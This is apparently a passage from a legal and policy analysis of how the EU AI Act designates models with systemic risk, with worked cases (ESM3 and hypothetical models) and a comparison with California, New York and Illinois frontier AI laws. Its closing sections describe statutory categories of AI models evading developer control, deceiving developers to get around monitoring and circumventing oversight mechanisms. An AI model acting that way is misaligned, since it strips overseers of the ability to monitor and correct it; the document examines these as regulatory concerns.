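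These objections are strongest when a model is close to a threshold. They are weaker when the AI Office is only deciding which models to look at first, and download counts could help with that.

The harder problem is whether the Act permits such reporting, which Röttger and colleagues do not address. It is doubtful that the Commission can demand user figures before designation, even from a model's own provider, and a company that hosts somebody else's model is usually not a model provider under the Act. The monthly reports would therefore need either voluntary cooperation or new legislation.

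### A worked count

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer offers a model through its own chat app and an API. Other companies have used the API to build 200 apps, 20 of which are large enough to report how many users they have.

| Where people use the model | Users reported in one month | Error in the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app, signed in | 1,200,000 | None |
| Chat app, not signed in (internet addresses) | 300,000 | 100,000 are second addresses of people already counted |
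| API accounts | 8,000 | 200 belong to the companies behind the apps |
| 20 large apps | 2,100,000 | 500,000 of these people also use the chat app |
| 180 small apps | Not reported | 400,000 people, of whom 150,000 appear elsewhere in the table |
| **Total** | **3,608,000** | **The true number of people is 3,257,800** |

The developer's own records show 1,508,000 users, 46% of the true number, because 200 of its API accounts represent 2.5 million app users. Röttger and colleagues warn about this under-counting, and adding the app companies' reports corrects most of it.

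The correction introduces double counting, which makes the reported total 11% too high. If the threshold were 3.5 million, the reported total would exceed it but the true total would not. Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect of double counting to be negligible. In this example, that is true of the 200 API accounts, but not of the 500,000 people who use both the chat app and another app, who are a seventh of the total. Whether real overlaps are that large is unknown.

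Companies can't easily remove duplicate users, because they would have to compare user lists. A survey could help, since people can usually say which apps they use even if they can't name the model behind them. The Commission could also allow a margin of error, as it could for benchmark scores.

### Open, switched and shared models

Users of open-weight models are the hardest to count. Anyone can host such a model, so the developer may not know how many people use it, and downloads without registration produce no "registered" users. Röttger and colleagues would count both public hosting and private hosting, such as a company running the model for its own staff, but not individuals running it for themselves. The exemption for small hosts could still hide many users. If the cut-off were 5,000 users and 300 hosts each served 4,000, the authority would miss 1.2 million users. Hosts may also offer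 modified versions, and the total depends on whether the Commission treats those as the same model. Designation may also be unfair to the developer, because it would impose duties based on a level of use that the developer cannot see or reduce.

Reach is also hard to measure when a product switches between models. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, because it had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* notes that OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly recipients of ChatGPT search. That figure covers a product feature, so the Commission could not use it as the reach of any one model behind it.

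The choice of N can then decide the result. Suppose a person sends a chatbot 24 requests in a month, and the software divides them equally among three models. The person counts as a user of none of the models if use means more than ten requests, but of all three if it means more than five. Counting model versions separately causes a similar problem, because a company that replaces its model every few months could move all its users to a new one overnight, restarting the count each time. Treating close versions as one model would prevent this.

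Under point (f), a hospital group with one account and 20,000 staff is a single business user, as is a self-employed translator. Under the Digital Markets Act's rules, a company with 40 business accounts would count 40 times. Point (g) would count the hospital's staff only if each had a personal login. The AI Office could ask for the number of business accounts and the number of people using them, and rely mainly on the latter.

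### Whether reach alone can justify a designation

The argument for designating a model on reach alone starts with the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b), which would be redundant if a model always had to match the capabilities of the leading models. Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition, also supports this reading.

Röttger and colleagues explain why legislators might want to consider a model's market reach. A chatbot influences what its users read about an issue and how the issue is framed. One slanted answer hardly matters, but the same slant in millions of conversations could shift public opinion. The paper's examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, and one that spreads American cultural norms. A widely used model could have these effects without being among the most capable.

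They do not think reach alone could plausibly cause catastrophes, so they consider the harm probably less severe than what the most capable models might do. But they consider it almost certain that such harm is already occurring, because people use these models so widely and because it comes from ordinary use rather than misuse. They infer this from the scale of use and do not measure any effect on opinion.

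The main obstacle to designating a model on reach alone is the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), under which reach is only one way for a risk from high-impact capabilities to affect the market. Recital 111 presents reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the same sentence begins "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", which weakens its support for designation on reach alone.

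How strict this obstacle is depends on the meaning of "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three readings. If the whole category of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, very little would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the risk only had to come from abilities that advanced models share with weaker ones, such as writing text, almost any widespread harm could qualify. Under a middle reading, a risk is specific if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the middle reading is correct under current law.

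On that reading, the best policy argument for a reach trigger is also a legal argument against it. Röttger and colleagues want to regulate reach because its risks do not depend on advanced capabilities, but Article 3(65) excludes such risks. Hacker and colleagues do accept large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models for so many purposes. That reasoning helps the case for designating a popular leading model, but not a popular model of middling ability.

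The Commission could argue that Article 51 sets its own conditions for classification and that a definition elsewhere cannot add another. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The EU courts have not settled the point, but a designation based only on popularity would be easy to challenge. The words "or an impact" can still have an effect if the Commission uses reach to support a close case on capability, such as a model that scores slightly below the leading models on benchmarks but has tens of millions of users.

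Designation would also be a poor remedy for these harms. Röttger and colleagues found that under the third draft of the Code of Practice, providers could include tests for bias in their risk reports, but duties such as protecting the model's weights would do little about bias. According to Hacker and colleagues, the final Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It covers discrimination only through a more general step in which providers look for other risks.

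The Digital Services Act suits the largest chatbots better than the AI Act does. ChatGPT's designation obliges OpenAI to assess risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights, and the Commission did not have to compare its capabilities with those of other models. Such a designation also does not end just because a better product appears, whereas a model can lose its systemic-risk status under the AI Act as more capable models are released. But the Digital Services Act would not cover a mediocre model that served 60 million people through hundreds of apps if none of those apps reached 45 million users.

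Closing that gap would probably require changing the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the thresholds that determine which providers have the heavier duties, and reach could then be one of those thresholds. Röttger and colleagues leave the decision on whether to adopt a trigger based only on reach to policymakers, but warn that it would burden more companies, draw attention away from the most capable models and require the AI Office to build expertise in social harms as well as safety.

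## Deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones, with worked cases

Once the Commission has test results and user numbers for a model, it has to decide whether they show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

### What the equivalence test requires

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to take all seven criteria into account, but sets no weights, minimum scores or number of criteria that must be met. The Commission could therefore designate a model because of two criteria even if the other five weighed against designation, as long as it examined all seven and explained why the two mattered more. If it skipped a criterion, even one it had no data on, the provider would have an easy ground for a legal challenge.

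The list also looks closed, because the Annex does not present the criteria as examples and the Act gives the Commission a separate power to update them. It omits several facts a regulator might want to weigh, including a model's harmful tendencies, its provider's safeguards and whether anyone can download its weights. Two models with the same scores and number of users would be equal under Annex XIII, even if one had open weights that its developer could never withdraw.

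The best guide to how the European Commission would judge capabilities is the reverse case, in which a provider argues that its model does not belong in the upper tier despite being trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In its guidelines, the Commission advises the provider to submit actual or forecast benchmark results, along with other facts that bear on capabilities, such as the number of parameters, data curation, modalities, expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can take in at once). The Commission then assesses whether the model is "amongst the most advanced models". It does not ask for user numbers, which suggests that it sees this mainly as a question about capabilities. It could hardly apply a looser standard when designating a model, because it then has to prove the point itself.

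### A different comparison in Recital 111

Article 51(1)(b) compares the candidate with the most advanced models. Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition, instead refers to capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold", meaning those of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, few models had passed that threshold and most of those were among the most advanced, so the two comparisons gave similar results. Since then, the most advanced models have moved far ahead of the weakest models above the threshold.

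Two older models show how the recital's comparison and the Article's can give different answers. By Meta's count, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines' formula for large language models (6 × parameters × training tokens) gives 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B nevertheless scored higher in the worked example by Hobbhahn and colleagues. Under the recital's comparison, it would have been a candidate for designation because it matched a model above the threshold. Under the Article's comparison, it would have had to match the most advanced models.

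The Article prevails where it conflicts with the recital, so a decision that relied on the recital's comparison alone would be weak. The recital still has some force as a fairness argument, since it is odd to regulate Llama 3.1 405B more strictly than a stronger model trained with less computing power. The Commission's cleanest way to fix this would be to raise the compute threshold by delegated act, because lowering the bar for designation under Annex XIII would add more models that are far behind the leaders.

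### How the bar moves

Each stronger release raises the bar for high-impact capabilities, because Article 3(64) defines them by the most advanced models. Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a rough idea of how fast the bar rises. OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) scores 128.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. Between the last two, OpenAI's best score rose by about 1.3 points a month.

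A model that scores 150 clears one of these references easily and misses another by a wide margin:

| Reference | Bar | Result for a model at 150 | When the Commission might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | Clears it by 21 points | If it wanted a fixed bar, which its guidelines reject |
| GPT-5 | 150 | Equals it | If it judged the model against the leaders of August 2025 |
| Six months behind GPT-6 Astra (interpolated) | About 159 | Misses it by 9 points | If it counted every model within six months of the leader as one of the most advanced |
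| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | Misses it by 17 points | If only the best model counted |

A bar set some months behind the leader depends less on one company's release dates and gives "most advanced" a meaning that a provider can check. But any particular lag is arbitrary, which is one more reason to set it in a delegated act.

The level a model must match also rises during an investigation. If the Commission took six months to get from its first tests to a decision, a model that equalled the leader at the start would be about 8 points behind at the end. The EU courts judge a decision on the facts at the date of its adoption, so the Commission would need to repeat the comparison shortly before deciding. It should test the version then on sale, because the candidate may have improved in the meantime and, under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the same provider does not create a new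 model.

### What "most advanced" leaves open

The Act refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural, without saying how many. If only the best one or two counted, hardly any model could be equivalent to them, and the compute presumption, the main route to systemic-risk classification, would cover many models that should not be classified that way. The Commission's phrase "amongst the most advanced" fits a larger group better, but its guidelines do not say how large.

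It is also unclear which models can count among the most advanced. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before their developers place them on the market, so a laboratory's unreleased model should not count. Models supplied only to selected customers or sold only outside the EU are harder cases. Which models count could matter a great deal if companies held back their best models for months.

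Safeguards complicate the comparison too. If the reference model refuses many requests about cyberattacks and the candidate refuses none, a cyber benchmark will overstate the candidate's capability relative to the reference model. The Commission could test both models without safeguards, or use only tasks that neither refuses. Hacker and colleagues raise the possibility that one of the most advanced models might present no systemic risk, for instance because its guardrails are near-perfect. They would not classify such a model as posing systemic risk, but the Commission would, because its guidelines treat safeguards as a way to manage a risk that still exists.

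When a model's abilities are uneven, it is unclear whether it must match the most advanced models overall or only in one important respect. Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities" without saying "all", so a loose reading would cover any general-purpose model with a single outstanding skill. An overall comparison is more faithful to Recital 111, which links high-impact capabilities with generality, but it could miss a model whose one outstanding skill is dangerous.

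Finally, the Act does not define how close two models must be to count as "equivalent". Finding no significant difference between them would not prove equivalence, because a small test often finds none. The Commission would do better to fix a tolerance in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Suppose it accepted a success rate up to 10 percentage points below the reference model's, and the candidate scored 3 points below. With a standard error of 4 points, the 95% interval would run from about 11 points below to 5 points above, so the candidate might still be outside the tolerance. Four times as many attempts would cut the standard error to 2 points. If the candidate still scored 3 points below, the interval would run from about 7 points below to 1 point above, which would show equivalence.

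### Case 1: ESM3, a model of proteins

ESM3, which designs proteins, is the only real model in these four cases. According to the developers' own account in Biohub's *ESM3*, a scientist supplies part of a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The developers used it to design a new green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make parts of a cell glow. They made 96 designs in the laboratory and picked one that glowed, though it was 50 times dimmer than natural versions. Starting from that design, they made 96 more. One of these was about as bright as natural versions, although its sequence was only 58% similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

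In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue that providers of models like ESM3 should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, turning it into a weapon and learning from tests. They call these judgements subjective and have not checked them by experiment. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

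**Is it general-purpose?** The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 may not be one. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. ESM3 also does several jobs without retraining, such as predicting a protein's structure, finding a sequence that would fold into a given structure and labelling a protein's function. But these tasks all concern proteins, and Qureshi and colleagues think the Act leaves open whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough.

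The Commission's guidelines are much less favourable. Besides compute, their indicative criterion requires the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates none of these. The Commission explains that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives them such a wide range of abilities. ESM3 does accept keywords for a protein's function, but only from a fixed vocabulary, which falls far short of conversation. The guidelines allow exceptions for unusually general models, but they also exclude narrow models of physical systems, and ESM3 comes close to that description.

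The compute half of the criterion causes a problem that Qureshi and colleagues overlook. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the figure for the smallest ESM3 and conclude that every version exceeds 10^23. That figure belongs to the largest version, since Biohub reports just over 10^24 FLOP for the model with 98 billion parameters. The smaller versions fall well below the line:

| Version | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Access |
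|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1.4 billion | About 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 times below | Anyone can download it |
| Medium | 7 billion | About 2.5 × 10^22 | 4 times below | Through the developer's interface |
| Large | 98 billion | About 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above | Through the developer's interface |

The guidelines' formula gives a similar answer for the small version. The model card *esm3-sm-open-v1* reports 771 billion tokens of training data, and 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion is about 6.5 × 10^21, still 15 times below the threshold. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version because a malicious user could run it most easily. But only the large version meets the compute criterion, and it is available only through an interface with safety filters.

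Qureshi and colleagues see the mention of biological sequences in point (d) of Annex XIII as evidence that the legislators had biological risks in mind. The same point's reference to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality" may help their case more, because it suggests that the bar can differ between kinds of model. The Commission could then compare a protein model with the best protein models instead of the best chatbots. However, the Annex does not give a threshold for any modality, and being the best in a modality cannot be enough by itself. The best model of birdsong, for example, would not pose a systemic risk. The Commission would also need to show that the model's ability creates a risk of the kind in Article 3(65), which is much more plausible for protein design than for birdsong.

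Even then, point (d) is a criterion for judging general-purpose models and cannot turn a specialist model into one.

If the Commission did get past this obstacle, the seven criteria would look like this for the large version:

| Criterion | ESM3, large version | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 98 billion | Slightly for: very large for a biological model, though not for a language model |
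| (b) Data | About 1.8 trillion training tokens | Against: about a tenth of Qwen2.5-72B's total |
| (c) Compute | About a tenth of 10^25 FLOP | Against |
| (d) Modalities | Protein sequence, structure and function | Strongly for |
| (e) Capabilities | Excellent at protein design; no general language, coding or agent skills | Against, outside biology |
| (f) Business users | Unknown | Unclear |
| (g) End-users | Unknown | Unclear |

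Biohub offers ESM3 through SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for machine learning. If the Commission read "made available" in point (f) literally, the law might therefore presume that ESM3 has a high impact on the EU market, even though it is a specialist tool for biologists.

The provider could also point out that, according to *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed virus data and some proteins of dangerous organisms from the open version's training set. Removing data changes what the model can do, so the Commission could not dismiss this argument as it dismisses arguments about safeguards. The argument is weaker for an open model because users could try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, and the Commission could test how well that works.

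The Commission is therefore unlikely to designate ESM3 under the current guidelines. The EU courts generally expect it to follow its own guidelines or explain any departure, and designating ESM3 would depart from the examples in them. Designation would also have little practical benefit at first, because ESM3 came out in 2024 and the Act gives providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

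Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to both designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines. Revising the guidelines first would make more sense, because the designation would then rest on a published reading of the law. But dropping the language requirement would bring only the large version of ESM3 within the guidelines. To include the open version, the Commission would also have to lower the compute threshold or rely on the exception for unusually general models. Qureshi and colleagues also propose amending the Act so that Annex XIII could apply to models that are not general-purpose, or adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

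The outcome would change if a developer trained a single network on both ordinary text and proteins. That model could be general-purpose, and its protein capabilities would count under point (d). If a developer only gave a chatbot access to ESM3, the two would remain separate models in one system. ESM3 would be one of the chatbot's tools, which is relevant to point (e) when assessing the chatbot.

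### Case 2: an efficient language model near the frontier

The remaining cases use GPT-6 Astra as the reference model. The candidate's numbers and any success rates given for GPT-6 Astra are hypothetical.

A developer trains a language model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It uses distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, known as the parent. The parent has 500 billion parameters and generates a trillion tokens of training material, of which the developer keeps a tenth. The European Commission's guidelines determine what counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold:

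| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the training material | 2 × 500 billion × 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes, including the discarded nine-tenths |
| Further training | Assumed | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the parent | Assumed | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| **Total that counts** | | **5.6 × 10^24** | |

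The second calculation uses 2 instead of 6 because generating text takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of training on it. The model stays below the threshold although training its parent took 20 times the threshold. If the developer had used synthetic data that was already public, the compute used to generate that data would not count either. The guidelines also accept compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was just over 10^25.

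If the developer also made the parent, the Commission may not need Annex XIII. The guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mention distillation as a technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends. The Commission could argue that the small model belongs to a parent that is already in the upper tier. The developer could reply that the small model had its own large pre-training run, which is where a lifecycle begins under the guidelines. That reply is convincing for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, but less so for one made by shrinking the parent. If another company made the parent, the Commission would have to rely on designation.

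| Criterion | Hypothetical fact | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 30 billion | Against |
| (b) Data | 20 trillion tokens, carefully filtered | For, mainly on quality |
| (c) Compute | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Against, though more than half the threshold |
| (d) Modalities | Text and images; near the best on text, weaker on images | For, on text |
| (e) Capabilities | 163 on Epoch's index; 57% success on long tasks, against 60% for the reference | Strongly for |
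| (f) Business users | 3,000 | No presumption of high market impact |
| (g) End-users | 400,000 | Neutral |

The criteria that point against designation measure how the developer built the model, while those in favour measure what it can do. The Commission has good reason to give the capability criteria more weight, because the Act uses size and compute to approximate capability, and here the Commission has direct measurements of it. The 3-point difference in success rates would also fall within a 10-point tolerance if the Commission ran enough attempts.

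The provider's best argument would be that its model has learned to imitate the parent on familiar tests but does much worse on unfamiliar work. The Commission could check this with private tests and new kinds of task. If the model scored about as well on those, the Commission would probably designate it. Designation on criteria other than training compute makes most sense for this kind of model.

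The designation might not last long. The model scores 163, which is 4 points above a bar set six months behind GPT-6 Astra, but a bar rising 1.3 points a month would pass it in about three months. The provider could first ask for reassessment six months after the decision, when the bar would be at about 167. Unless the provider had improved the model by then, the provider would have a strong case for removing the designation.

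### Case 3: a modest model with very wide use

This model has 8 billion parameters and powers a free assistant on cheap phones and in hundreds of apps. Its training took 6 × 8 billion × 10 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so it is large enough to be general-purpose under the guidelines.

| Criterion | Hypothetical fact | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 8 billion | Against |
| (b) Data | 10 trillion tokens of ordinary quality | Neutral |
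| (c) Compute | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the threshold | Against |
| (d) Modalities | Text and speech, well behind the best in both | Against |
| (e) Capabilities | 135 on Epoch's index, 32 points below the reference; no long tasks | Strongly against |
| (f) Business users | 45,000 | For: the Annex presumes high market impact |
| (g) End-users | 60 million | Strongly for |

The Commission could designate the model only on the basis of its reach, and the objection from Article 3(65) would probably persuade it not to.

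The Commission's best counter-argument would come from Recital 111. At 135, the model scores higher than GPT-4o and perhaps higher than some models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it has far more users than many of them. Under the recital's comparison, it could be equivalent in both capabilities and impact. But the Commission would be arguing for a fixed standard after rejecting one in its guidelines, and the provider would quote those guidelines.

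Reach would matter more if the model were stronger. If a later version scored 157 and still had 60 million users, it would be 2 points below the six-month bar, which is within the uncertainty of the tests and of the bar. The Commission could then reasonably treat the number of users as the deciding fact. The provider would find it harder to rely on Article 3(65), because the model's abilities would be close to those of the leading models.

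### Case 4: a modest model that works alone for long periods

The last model has 40 billion parameters and used 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in its main training run on 15 trillion tokens. Training it to use tools such as a command line and a web browser took another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is mediocre at answering questions but can keep working for hours.

| Criterion | Hypothetical fact | What it suggests |
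|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 40 billion | Against |
| (b) Data | 15 trillion tokens, plus many recorded tasks | Slightly for, on quality |
| (c) Compute | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Against, though more than half the threshold |
| (d) Modalities | Text and screenshots, behind the best in both | Against |
| (e) Capabilities | 148 on Epoch's index; with tools, 56% success on tasks that take people one to four hours, against 60% for the reference | Mixed: for on autonomy, against on general ability |
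| (f) Business users | 1,500 | No presumption of high market impact |
| (g) End-users | 20,000 | Against |

A model that matches the most advanced ones on some benchmarks but not others would be unusual, because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. The Commission should first rule out an error, such as training on the test tasks. But heavy training on tool use could produce a real gap.

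**Is the autonomy the model's own?** The provider's best objection is that the long work belongs to the system and not to the model. Testing the candidate and GPT-6 Astra in the same scaffold shows whether they perform equally well, but a very good scaffold could make both look capable. The Commission could therefore run a third, much weaker model in the same scaffold as a control:

| Hypothetical success on the same tasks | Candidate | Reference | Weak control | Interpretation |
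|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 56% | 60% | 12% | The candidate itself is capable of long work |
| Outcome B | 56% | 60% | 51% | The scaffold does most of the work |

Outcome B would nearly defeat the case for designation, since the weak control would look almost as "autonomous" as GPT-6 Astra. In outcome A, the provider could still argue that customers need to supply the tools, but that would not help it much, because point (e) expressly includes the tools a model has access to.

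The Commission's view that autonomy "can be decisive" is sound in a close case, because the Act assigns no weights to the criteria. It is less clear that autonomy could make up for a 19-point gap on a general index.

Autonomy has one advantage over reach as a ground for designation, because working alone for hours is itself an advanced capability. The harms from a popular but modest model do not depend on advanced capabilities, which is why Article 3(65) is such an obstacle in case 3. The Code of Practice also lists loss of control among its four specified risks. The Commission could therefore argue that the risk is specific to something that only the leading models, and this one, can do.

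The same reasoning might seem to apply to any outstanding skill. ESM3 is better than every chatbot at protein design, but that does not make it equal to the leading models overall. The Commission would therefore need to explain why autonomy is different. Its best explanation is that autonomy affects almost everything a model can be used for, whereas protein design is one field. This holds only if the model can work alone in many fields. A model that could do long software tasks but failed at long research or office tasks would look more like a specialist.

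The likely result depends on both the general score and the breadth of the autonomy:

| Score on Epoch's index | Long work matches the reference in software only | Long work matches it in several fields |
|---|---|---|
| 157, just below a six-month bar of 159 | Autonomy could tip the decision | Autonomy would probably tip the decision |
| 148, as in this case | Autonomy would only support other grounds, and designation is unlikely | Autonomy could be decisive, but the provider would have a serious case in court |
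| 135 | No designation | Autonomy would probably not be enough |

For the model at 148, the Commission should therefore focus on finding out whether the model can also work alone outside software. If it can, the index probably summarizes its abilities poorly, because the index consists largely of question-and-answer tests and gives little weight to the work the model does best. The Commission could say so in its decision and present the autonomy results as evidence of general capability. That would be easier to defend than treating autonomy as a separate trigger, which Annex XIII does not provide.

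## Whether other frontier AI laws are triggered by autonomy

Autonomy can play three roles in a frontier AI law. It can help decide which models the law covers, decide when a company must act on a model already covered, or form part of the definition of the harm the law is meant to prevent. Annex XIII, which mentions autonomy in criterion (e), is nearly alone in using it to help decide coverage, but other frontier AI laws use it in the other two ways.

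Coverage has a simple test: keep everything else about a model the same, change only its autonomy, and see whether its legal position changes.

### One coverage rule in three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

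The phrase "level of autonomy" appears in SB 53 only in the definition of an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The definition accepts any level, so it doesn't exclude any system on the basis of autonomy.

SB 53 would not cover the hypothetical autonomous model in case 4, even if it could work unaided for a month, because its training used only about one-seventeenth of California's compute threshold. The law would cover a foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations even if that model could only answer questions one at a time.

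New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Lawmakers then replaced this rule with California's, and Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended version has a 10^26 threshold (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

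Illinois then enacted SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with the same compute threshold and $500 million revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing one regulatory template. A model's autonomy does not affect whether any of the three laws covers it.

One clue about why is in SB 53, which requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Autonomy does badly on all three. Nobody can measure it before training, and even afterwards the result can depend heavily on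 the scoring rules, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The third consideration is less decisive than the first two, because compute is also hard for outsiders to verify.

The California legislature knew this left a gap. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The European Commission can fill such a gap by designating an individual model.

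### Unsupervised conduct as a kind of harm

Autonomy is much more prominent in how these laws define harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
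- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Illinois uses the same definition almost word for word. New York's is probably very similar, since Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois's definitions closely follow those in both earlier laws.

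Two of the three items concern autonomy, but they depend on whether a person is in control, not on how long a model can work unaided. A model could meet the definition by launching a ruinous cyberattack on its own within seconds, but not by working for a week under close supervision.

SB 53's definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A designation raises a similar question, which a weak control model would help answer: whether the model or the scaffold produced the result. California would face the question after an accident, with a known chain of events to examine, while the Commission would have to answer it in advance.

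These definitions also affect when a company must report an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", two of which involve control. One is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The other is a model using deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A frontier developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In Illinois the limit is 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

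The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the loss-of-control item as also covering major property damage. But under the enacted text, property damage alone counts only through the item for harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a $1 billion threshold.

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a cyberattack, and it may well happen without meaningful oversight. But if it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would probably have to report it under SB 53 only if the models had also deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

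Other details widen or narrow the effect:

- Small frontier developers must report incidents too, but the civil penalty in SB 53 applies only to large ones.
- The whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, not only frontier models. An employee who assesses safety at a frontier developer can therefore be protected when reporting a danger from a model below 10^26 operations.
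- Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their safety frameworks must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during that use.

### When a company's own threshold has legal force

In California, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

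Suppose a company's framework commits staff to monitoring a model's every action when they run it internally, once its 50% time horizon passes 40 hours. A new model reaches 50 hours, and a team runs it unmonitored for a month. The company has then broken the law under SB 53, whereas without SB 53 it would only have broken a promise. The model's autonomy determines when this legal duty applies, although legislators did not choose the 40-hour threshold or require one of that kind.

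SB 53's good-faith defence covers only misleading statements, so the company could not use it to excuse the lapse. The company could still have avoided the violation in other ways.

The company could have changed the framework first. After a material change, a developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nothing in SB 53 forbids a change that weakens a commitment. The company could have raised the threshold from 40 hours to 80 the day before the model's test results arrived and published its justification a few weeks later. The justification would at least let critics connect the change to the results.

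The company could also have written the commitment loosely. "We will consider further safeguards for highly autonomous models" is almost impossible to breach. Because companies are penalized for breaking their commitments, a vague framework is the safest legally. But the framework must still describe how the company approaches thresholds for catastrophic risk, a term that includes a model evading control. A framework that left out evading control would be hard to defend, though one that relied on tests for deception and never mentioned time horizons could probably be defended.

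A $1 million penalty matters little to a company with $500 million in revenue. It is 0.2% of that revenue, whereas fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

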